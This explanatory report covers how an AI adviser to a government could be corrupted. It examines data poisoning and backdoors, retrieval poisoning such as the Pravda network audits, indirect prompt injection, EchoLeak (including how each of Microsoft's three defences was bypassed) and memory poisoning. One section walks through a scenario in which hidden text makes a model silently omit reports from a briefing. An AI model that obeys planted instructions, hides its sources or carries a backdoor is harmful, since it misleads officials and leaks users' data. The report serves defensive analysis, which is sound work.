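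Souly and colleagues then tried a subtler backdoor, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they continued training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the proportion of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs, again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

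Further training on clean text weakened the language switch. The success rate started near 100% and fell slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. The team had only three runs and declined to explain why the speeds differed. The result suggests that poisoned documents used early in pretraining could lose their effect by the end. The team did not test whether either backdoor survives realistic post-training.

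The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The team planted a backdoor that made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In a later fine-tuning study, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted behaviour was answering "Michael" in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behaviour appeared in 42% to 62% of tests at its peak in each run, regardless of how much clean data the researchers added, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, adding clean data weakened the behaviour once the average batch (the group of examples a model processes in one training step) held less than one poisoned example. The amount of clean data therefore seems to make little difference only when the number of poisoned examples is above some minimum.

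*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poison changed during pretraining and did not depend on size alone. An attacker therefore can't assume that 250 poisoned documents would be enough for a much larger commercial model, although nothing published so far suggests that size alone will protect one.

### Planting beliefs and preferences

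An intelligence service that wants to mislead a rival needs the rival's model to say something false and plausible. Gibberish is of little use, except perhaps to disable an AI adviser in a crisis. Fewer experiments have tried to plant plausible falsehoods than to produce gibberish, and their results are weaker.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. To test belief manipulation, they chose 50 pairs of products, such as two makes of printer, and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. They wrote 50 questions about each. Forty went into the training data as conversations in which an assistant always favoured the product they had picked or gave the wrong fact. They used the other ten as the test. They counted the attack as a success if the model assigned a higher probability to the answer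 they wanted than to its opposite.

Poisoned models leaned toward the planted answers on both products and facts, and still did so after post-training. The 7-billion-parameter model, when asked whether Texas is larger than California, answered that Texas was slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states. This is worrying in an adviser because an official who wanted to check the claim would find false supporting figures in the same answer.

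The team used a lot of poisoned data, however. A 0.1% share is 100 million tokens, or at least a million for each comparison if the team spread them evenly, whereas the 250 gibberish documents totalled 420,000 tokens. The team tested smaller shares, down to 0.0001%, only on its own gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%.

Alber and colleagues tested a much smaller dose of medical misinformation in a *Nature Medicine* study (2025). They worked with The Pile, a widely used training set that includes high-quality medical literature, and had an AI model write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles, harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*,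 reports that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language tests. A hospital or defence ministry that relied on such tests to choose a model would not have detected the poisoning.

TechSpot reports that the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the attackers had not targeted. This would be a drawback for an intelligence service, since errors on unrelated subjects give the victim more chances to notice the problem. TechSpot also reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% dose. That is probably a total, whereas the 4.8% is an increase over the clean model.

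The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This assumes that the number of articles needed grows in proportion to the training data, since both are twenty times as large as in the experiment. If the 250-document result carried over to false beliefs, 2,000 articles might be enough, but nobody has shown that it does. The $100 also covers only the writing, not the expense of getting 40,000 articles past a developer's filters.

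The most useful follow-up for judging slanted advice is by Graf and colleagues, whose poison imitated public comments on web pages. They used three pairs of competitors (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short questions and answers for each, all favouring one side for reasons such as safety or cost. Forty went into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. On the other 20, the team checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company or to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The results for the largest model, averaged over the three pairs, were:

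| Poisoned share of training tokens | Score after pretraining | Score after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Before instruction tuning (post-training on example conversations), the slant was clear even at the smallest dose, and a hundred times as much poison did not double it. After tuning, two or three points of slant remained. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose, and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the team wrote the poison as plain text, without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept none of the effect.

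This does not fit well with the lasting shifts that Zhang and colleagues found in models up to five times as large. Their study used different post-training data and many more comparisons, and either could explain the discrepancy. It is too early to say whether a slant like this would survive in a commercial model.

### From gibberish to a strategic assessment

The best-known result in this field is that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish on cue. That number doesn't show how many it would take to corrupt an AI adviser. Producing gibberish requires no knowledge of the subject, and any gibberish will do, whereas a slanted assessment of, say, whether a rival is preparing a blockade has to be fluent, fit the other evidence in front of the model and come out the same way when officials word the question differently.

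The difficulty grows quickly, as an experiment from October 2026 shows. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues, describes planting a backdoor that made a model run a harmful command on its user's computer. The smallest dose was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than in the 250 gibberish documents. After post-training, a model with 4 billion parameters produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even though it had 32 tries at each prompt and needed to succeed only once. Larger doses and a different type of trigger worked far better. The comparison isn't exact, because the gibberish models never went through post-training, but it suggests that the number of documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour.

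The command was also a fixed piece of text that the model could memorise. Hu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an attacker could plant behaviour that lasts as well without relying on a memorised string. Slanted judgement does not rely on such a string.

The belief experiments come closer to advice, but they used comparisons with two possible answers. The preference studies measured which of two prepared sentences the model was more likely to produce. Neither team gave a model a file of cables and asked what a government should do. In that test, the evidence in the file might well outweigh the planted opinion.

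A small average slant is also worth much more to a company than to an intelligence service. If a chatbot recommends one make of printer to 54 customers in 100, up from 51, the manufacturer sells more printers. A service that needs a commander to misread one ship's cargo on one night gains almost nothing from a three-point increase. A small slant could matter over years, for instance by making a rival's analysts a little too relaxed about a country's armed forces, but then it would be extremely hard to tell from an ordinary difference of opinion.

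Obscure subjects may be an exception. The web has very little text about a particular port, militia or deputy minister compared with what it has about Boeing or Airbus. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in a language with few web pages. The same should apply to a subject with few pages, where a few hundred false documents might make up most of the model's training text on it. This is conjecture, but analysts would want help with just this kind of subject.

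### Filtering, deduplication and curated data

Poisoning is harder than laboratory experiments suggest, because those experiments put the poison straight into the training data, while developers already discard most of what crawlers collect. To measure how much harder, Graf and colleagues took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and found public comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones on private copies of those pages, so that no poison reached a live site, and ran the copies through the open filtering software for Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Rules on matters such as length and repetition, a language check and a quality score then removed all but 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying these figures gives a poisoned comment about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data from a randomly chosen page.

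At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would mean trying roughly 190,000 pages, which the team considers within reach of automated commenting software. But the calculation combines two experiments that used different kinds of text. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and contained long stretches of gibberish, whereas the comments averaged 37.5 words of fluent English. A filter that passes a page with one of these comments might reject a page full of random characters, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant a behaviour. Commercial developers also use their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter.

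The poison itself caused few of the removals. Pages with their original comments survived at a rate of 7.2%, not much higher than the rate for poisoned pages. Quality filters remove badly written text, and a competent propagandist can write well. Zhang and colleagues likewise expected that filters might catch gibberish but would miss most planted beliefs, which are ordinary English sentences.

Deduplication helps against an attacker who posts the same page a thousand times. It made no difference in the comment experiment, presumably because each comment was on a different page and the software compared whole documents. An attacker with a language model can also reword the same claim indefinitely. Hu and colleagues used an AI model to vary the topic and style of their documents, and found that pages stating the planted rule in ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a technical note, mostly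 worked better than imitation conversations. The more effective documents were therefore also harder to filter out. If a few hundred documents are enough, as they note, a filter has to catch almost all of them to help.

Some developers have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting therefore seems to be a poor defence against deception, though a good one against sabotage.

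More promising defences rely on knowing where text came from. A developer could strip out comments before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat new additions with suspicion. Websites could also require a login to comment. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to that one system would help widely. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a claim only if many separate sites carry it. That would make an attack harder, but it would also discard true reports that appear in only one place, which are often the ones an intelligence analyst needs.

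Medicine has a further safeguard that strategy lacks. Alber and colleagues checked their models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and treatments. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. A ministry could check a ship's tonnage in a similar way, but it couldn't check claims about a rival government's intentions because no database records them.

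A developer could also train only on vetted sources, but a large model needs far more data than anyone could vet by hand. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 500 billion parameters. Curation is more practical in post-training, where the datasets are smaller and people check many of the examples. Poison added there has fewer later stages of training to survive, so a hostile service would have good reason to try. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, although researchers have studied this possibility much less than poisoning through the web. A service that recruited one of those contractors would be using a human spy to corrupt the AI adviser.

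## Planting false documents where an adviser looks things up

A false document planted in a retrieval corpus can affect answers as soon as the adviser's search program can find it, so the attacker does not have to wait for a developer to train a model on it. Post-training can't weaken the document's effect, because the document never becomes part of the model's weights. However, it has no effect until somebody asks a question that retrieves it.

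### How retrieval works

Researchers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anybody asks anything, a program called an encoder turns each passage in the corpus into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. The encoder has learned to give similar coordinates to passages with similar meanings, so a report that a freighter has docked ends up near a question about when the ship arrived. When an official asks a question, the system goes through four steps:

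1. The encoder turns the question into an embedding as well.
2. The search program gives every passage a score for how well its embedding matches the question's. A common score is the dot product: multiply the first number in one list by the first number in the other, do the same with the second numbers and so on, then add up the results.
3. The program picks the *k* passages with the highest scores. Five is a common choice for *k*.
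4. The language model receives those passages along with the question and writes an answer from them.

The score measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question. It doesn't depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true, though a system's designers can add a check on the source.

A planted document therefore has to meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieval condition and the generation condition. First, it must score well enough to be among the *k* passages, because otherwise the model never sees it. Second, it must cause the model to give the false answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict. For example, a text that merely repeats the question gets an excellent score but contains no answer.

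Zou and colleagues check the generation condition by showing the model the planted text alone. They describe both conditions as necessary, but a document can fail that check and still mislead. It might supply one false detail that leads to a wrong conclusion only when combined with genuine documents. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) built a test for this kind of attack, which they call split knowledge.

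### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Zou and colleagues imagined an attacker who could add a few texts to a corpus but could not read the corpus or use the model. In the version described here, the attacker could not use the search program either. They took 100 factual questions from each of three standard question sets, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five short texts per question. Each text had one part to match the question and another to carry the false answer. The system retrieved five passages at a time. The results with Google's PaLM 2 model were:

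| Question set | Genuine texts in corpus | Attack success rate | Planted share of retrieved passages | Success rate without the matching part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 96% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 89% | 57% |

The results in the third column follow mostly from those in the fourth. The team planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so the model read almost nothing except false documents and predictably gave the false answer. It is more surprising that five texts could outrank millions of genuine ones, which they did partly because the attackers knew the exact wording of each question.

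The false reports in the last column are more worrying because they succeeded more than half the time with nothing added to help the search program find them. An ordinary false article about a subject already resembles the questions people ask about it.

### Rewording, competing documents and defences

A hostile service has to guess how officials will phrase their questions. In tests of *SilentRetrieval*, an attack that researchers published in 2026, 32.3% of the successful attacks failed when the questions were reworded, most often because the new wording made the search program fetch different passages. In a corpus of 5 million texts, a planted text was among the top ten results for 79.3% of questions.

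Assuming five planted texts per question is also generous to the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one and still reported better results than earlier attacks. Dahal and Xiong compared planting one passage with planting five, using PoisonedRAG's passages and a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On HotpotQA, the false answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses with one passage and in 96 with five.

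Those counts include responses that mention the false answer in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong had a second AI model judge whether each response endorsed the false answer, and the count fell from 60 to 35, with another 9 uncertain. On Natural Questions, it fell from 64 to 42. One false passage among five still misled this model in more than a third of cases, but much of the research uses the cruder count and probably overstates the danger.

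They also tried several defences on the same questions:

- An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence made things worse. With one planted passage, endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.
- TrustRAG, which filters the retrieved passages and tries to resolve conflicts between sources, cut endorsements to 11 and 7.
- A detector that looked for odd patterns in the retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one passage was false. With five false passages it caught none.

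The detector presumably failed because a false passage doesn't stand out when all the others are false too. A defence that compares documents needs some genuine ones, and whether any exist depends on the subject.

### The Pravda network

The closest thing to a large real-world trial is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. The sites publish nothing original and instead republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). They put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Hardly anybody visits the sites; The Decoder, a technology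 news site, cites an estimate of under 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected that the network was writing for AI systems because it published so many articles for so few readers. The group called the practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model), though its researchers wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists only of a "potential intent". Leaked documents give clearer evidence of intent in a different Russian operation. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a plan by the Social Design Agency, a company under Western sanctions, to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany and "train" six AI platforms. These were proposals, and a contractor has good reason to promise its clients a lot.

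Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of 5%. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim and only 34 cited a Pravda site. Four did what NewsGuard feared and cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

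#### How the questions produce the difference

According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, NewsGuard put each of 15 false claims to the chatbots in three ways: a neutral question, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a request from a supposed user who wanted to spread it. The last type mostly tests whether a chatbot will refuse to write propaganda, which doesn't affect an official who asks what happened at a port. Alyukov and colleagues used questions such as whether Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, an example from their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

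They also varied how obscure the subject was. Three of the 13 questions concerned claims that major news organisations had already debunked, five came from NewsGuard, and five repeated very specific stories that only Pravda sites carried. The three well-known claims drew no Pravda citations. All 34 came from the other ten questions, or about 11% of the answers to those ten. A researcher could therefore have reported either zero or 11% by choosing only famous falsehoods or only obscure ones.

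NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots, including several smaller products, while Alyukov and colleagues tested four. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing up repeated claims with claims that a chatbot had flagged as false. The second criticism is hard to assess because outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard sorted the answers. It did have separate categories, since according to The Decoder it counted 48.2% of answers as debunking the claim and 18.2% as inconclusive.

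#### Gaps in the available information

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is mainly data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, Pravda citations should turn up across all kinds of questions.

This is a good argument against the idea that the network has broadly changed what models learn in training, but a weaker one against the risk that a chatbot retrieves planted documents. A document planted in a data void meets the retrieval condition almost automatically, because nothing else matches the question, and no genuine passage contradicts it. That is close to the situation Zou and colleagues created, in which all five texts were false. A void can explain how a false document reached the answer, but it doesn't show whether somebody put it there for that purpose. Alyukov and colleagues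 accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that Pravda does, since its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

An attacker can also create a void by inventing an event, because honest reporters don't cover something that didn't happen until somebody notices the story and debunks it. A Lawfare article on how propagandists exploit such voids gives the example of a Danish F-16 pilot who never existed.

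### The newest measurements

Three audits from 2026 cover different parts of the problem.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in mid-July. The test asked a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries that search engines show above their results did worse than either.

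The think tank Demos studied material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under EU sanctions. The sample was 3,000 answers from five models, according to *AI Manipulation*, a page by Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report.

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about data voids, meaning claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media have not covered. In one case, Mistral confirmed that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, but according to GDI it had not.

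| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Pravda network claims, including requests for propaganda | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Well-known and obscure Pravda claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | Recent false stories from three states | About 75% debunked the story |
| Demos, 2026 | One sanctioned outlet's stories | About 17% supported the claim |
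| GDI, 2026 | Data voids only | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |

GDI's 70% includes answers that named the source and warned the reader, so it sounds worse than it is beside the other results. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it (roughly 34% of all answers), and Claude in 28% (roughly 20%). Demos also had a large middle category. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), 31% of answers used the outlet's stories without saying where they came from, and 52% refuted them.

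The audits that used claims already known to be false probably understate how exposed a government is in a crisis. NewsGuard had fact-checked every story NPR used, and a chatbot with web access may be able to find a fact-check. Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. A hostile service would want the government to decide before a fact-check appears. Nobody has measured how chatbots handle false stories in their first few hours, and none of these audits tested a government's adviser.

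The answers also vary from one attempt to the next. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from no evidence of a takeover to a takeover presented as settled fact. An attacker therefore cannot count on a particular official getting the intended answer, and the official could avoid some errors by asking again.

### Comparison with a double agent's reports

The German intelligence officers who sent Garbo's reports to Berlin were loyal to Germany. An AI adviser that accurately summarises a planted document is in much the same position, because the attacker has corrupted the evidence but not the adviser. Testing a model for backdoors will not find a false web page, just as a background check on those officers would not have exposed Garbo.

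A double agent's reputation lends credibility to the material he passes on, and MI5 took years to build Garbo's. A new web page has no such record, but if the adviser treats all retrieved passages alike, the attacker gets much of the same trust without having to build one. If the adviser gives more weight to sources that have been right before, the attacker has to do what MI5 did and run a site that publishes accurate news for a long time before the one important lie. The Pravda sites have not done this, and a list of known propaganda sites is enough to identify them.

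Both methods can also make one source look like several. MI5's invented sub-agents appeared to confirm each other, and a model may count 150 websites republishing one story as 150 confirmations. To correct for this, an adviser would have to count a story's original sources rather than the pages that repeat it.

A good adviser may pass on a false claim with a warning, but people who relay the answer may drop the warning. Claude's answer about Volnoye attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, much as a careful analyst would. In one of NPR's examples, Meta AI put its warning in the sixth paragraph. A staff officer who cuts either answer to one line for a commander could easily leave out the warning, which is the most useful part.

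### Source ranking, provenance records and closed corpora

Source ranking means telling the search program or the model to prefer reliable publishers. It should work well on subjects those publishers cover, but in a data void there is nothing better to prefer. Blocking bad sites does not necessarily block their stories either. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site, according to The Decoder's report on a later NewsGuard audit. GDI, which favours blocklists, tested one with 191 sites on Claude. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed (10 and 13 of 34), and the sample was too small to show whether the list affected that number.

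Strict ranking would also hide many of the single-source reports that intelligence analysts need.

Provenance records show where each passage came from, when it entered the corpus and who changed it. They would let an analyst notice that every report of an event goes back to one ministry, or that a page appeared the day before. They don't show whether the original author was lying. Mistral correctly named the Russian defence ministry as its source for Volnoye and still answered yes.

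The record also has to include what the model read, because its citations don't fully show this. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support from the cited sources.

A closed collection, such as the approved guidance behind the Army's recruiting chatbot, keeps out anyone who can only publish on the web. An insider can still add a document, one of the entry routes that Zou and colleagues list, so a hostile service may still have to recruit a person. The service could also pass false information to a human source or an allied service and let the victim's own officers file the report. A closed collection is smaller than the web and may have more gaps, so a single report might be all the adviser has on a subject.

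Mistakes from outside can become official documents in the same way. Until somebody withdrew the false report about the Chinese ship, an adviser that searched the military's own reporting could have retrieved it as genuine intelligence.

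## Hiding instructions in material an adviser reads

A document in which every fact is true can still corrupt an AI adviser's answer if it contains a prompt injection and the model follows it. Early work on such attacks mostly concerned users who typed hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that once a chatbot could search the web or read email, a stranger could put instructions for somebody else's chatbot in a web page or message it would read. They called this indirect prompt injection. They found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot built on GPT-4, would follow instructions on a web page even when the person viewing the page could not see them.

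Governments now give strangers many openings to hide instructions in material an AI reads. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, 82% of 51 technology chiefs of US states and territories surveyed in 2025 said employees used generative AI in their daily work. The figure was 53% a year earlier. Typical tasks include summarising documents and answering email.

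### Data and commands in one channel

In the 1960s, AT&T's telephone network sent commands to its switches as tones on the same line as callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and the hacker John Draper found that a toy whistle from a box of breakfast cereal made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop callers from making sounds on the line. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 provided a lasting fix by moving the commands to a separate channel. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) that language models have the same weakness, since they receive instructions and data through one channel. Nobody knows how to give them a second one.

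Developers label the text a model receives to show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and post-training teaches the model to give some of these sources more authority. But the model only learns a tendency to respect the labels, and the software doesn't enforce them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this by putting identical passages of web text inside each of five labels and measuring how the model internally represented who was speaking. When the label and the writing style conflicted, the style had more influence on that representation.

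This makes an attacker's job easier, because he can't forge the labels but can imitate a style. Willison (2026), a programmer whose weblog tracks prompt injection, quotes the same research, in which some attack texts imitated the way a model writes when it reasons to itself. When the researchers reworded these texts to remove that style but keep the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

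Many security specialists compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form's surname field. If the website's software pastes this text into its own command, the database runs both. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never runs anything entered as a surname. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

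David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no separate place for data. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. Detection filters, clearer labels and better training all reduce the number of successful attacks, but a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

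Schneier is slightly more hopeful and thinks somebody may eventually separate the two channels. He says this is hard because people want the text a model reads to change how it behaves. For example, an officer might attach a style guide and ask the adviser to follow it. A rule against ever following instructions in a document would make the adviser safer but much less useful.

### From a planted document to an altered briefing

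Suppose a hostile service wants a headquarters to overlook a naval build-up at a particular port. A successful injection would go roughly like this:

1. The service puts an instruction where the adviser is likely to read it, for example on a web page about the port or in an email to the headquarters. White or tiny text hides it from human readers.
2. An officer asks the adviser to summarise the week's reporting on the port. The search program retrieves the planted page with the genuine reports, because they are all about the port.
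3. The model receives the officer's question and the retrieved passages together. It treats the hidden sentence as part of the request, and leaves out or plays down the reports of new ships.
4. The officer checks the citations, which lead to real documents that say what the summary claims.
5. The summary goes into a briefing.

The fourth step shows the main advantage of hidden instructions over a false document. An officer may get suspicious if a citation leads to an unfamiliar website, but a report left out of the summary has no citation to check. To notice the omission, he would have to know that the report existed or read the originals himself. Greshake and colleagues noted that the risk grows when the answer is hard to verify, such as when the sources are long or in a foreign language. Officers are most likely to want summaries of that sort of material.

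They also found that an injected model might run further searches for evidence to support the attacker's claim and show the user only some of its sources. The attacker may therefore be able to state a goal and leave the model to work out the details.

Any step can fail. The search program may not return the planted page, a filter may remove the hidden text, and the model may not follow the instruction or may flag it to the officer. Someone who follows the port closely might also notice that the summary is odd.

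### Leaking data, taking actions and slanting advice

An injection can make an assistant reveal information, take an action, or give misleading advice. Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated leaks in commercial products. In January 2026, for example, Willison described a flaw in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When a user asked it to summarise recent mail, instructions in a planted email could make it send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker. The company fixed the flaw.

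Unauthorised actions have also occurred outside demonstrations. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI model to sort incoming problem reports. Researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in a report's title could make the model run commands, and that an attacker could then obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The makers were slow to act on his warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version that installed another AI program on users' computers but did nothing worse. The Amazon Q incident of July 2025 involved instructions to take destructive action.

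There is less evidence on slanted advice. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an injection could distort summaries, but they gave individual examples and no success rates. The closest later demonstration to a falsified briefing came in July 2026, when Håkon Måløy showed that hidden text in a source document could make Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, alter the document a user was drafting from it. Microsoft had been working on the problem for 144 days, according to Willison, and still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

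Job applicants already try something similar by hiding text in their CVs to influence screening software. This is an everyday attempt to slant an adviser's judgement, though nobody seems to know how often it works. None of these cases involved an AI adviser to a government's leaders.

Some of the best defences against leaks would not stop an injection from misleading an official. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits the requests that ChatGPT can send to outside websites, which makes it harder for an injection to get stolen data out. OpenAI warns that an injection could still affect the accuracy of an answer. An attacker can therefore mislead an official through the answer itself, without ChatGPT sending anything to an outside website.

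### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions by searching an organisation's emails and files. The security company Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how the attack worked.

The attacker, who needed no account in the organisation, sent an employee an email that looked like normal business correspondence and contained no malware. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal documents. The email had instructions hidden among its ordinary sentences to put the most sensitive details available into a web address in the answer. The employee's software then automatically tried to load an image from that address, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The employee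 didn't have to click on anything and saw, at most, what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had put three defences in the way:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as a request to the human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- The software refused to load images from sites that Microsoft had not approved. The researchers sent the request through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the approved list.

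The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so nothing in the answer pointed the employee to the source.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to do anything, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, and the only known uses of EchoLeak were by the researchers themselves. Reddy and Gujral's description of it as the first real-world exploit of its kind is therefore accurate only in the sense that the product was in real-world use.

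EchoLeak was a way to steal data, but an attacker could also use its first part to mislead an employee. Two of the three defences existed to stop data from leaving, so an attacker who wanted only to change what Copilot told the employee mainly had to get past the classifier, and a politely worded email did that. The attacker would still have had to guess what the employee would ask about.

In a similar flaw called ShadowLeak, a planted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send inbox data to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's organisation could miss it in its own monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against the public.

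Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating outside text from internal text could have stopped EchoLeak. One method they suggest is to wrap outside text in special markers and tell the model never to obey anything inside them. This method looks weaker in light of the role-confusion experiments, since a model may give more weight to the style of a text than to its markers. Keeping outside emails away from the model would be more reliable, but the assistant then couldn't answer questions about them.

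### Poisoned memory

Some assistants save notes, such as what a user is working on, and load them in later conversations. In memory poisoning, an injection makes the assistant save a false claim or an instruction as one of these notes. The note may then affect an answer weeks later, when the user has forgotten the document that contained the injection, with no further action by the attacker.

A remembered fact can also be harder to check than a retrieved one, because a note may record the claim without the address of the web page it came from. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia recommends recording the source and date of every memory and letting doubtful ones expire. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, he said that researchers had produced most of the examples so far and that attackers did not yet use the method widely. IT Pro's sources mostly work for firms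 that sell security, so an admission that the threat is still small is probably more reliable than their predictions that it will grow.

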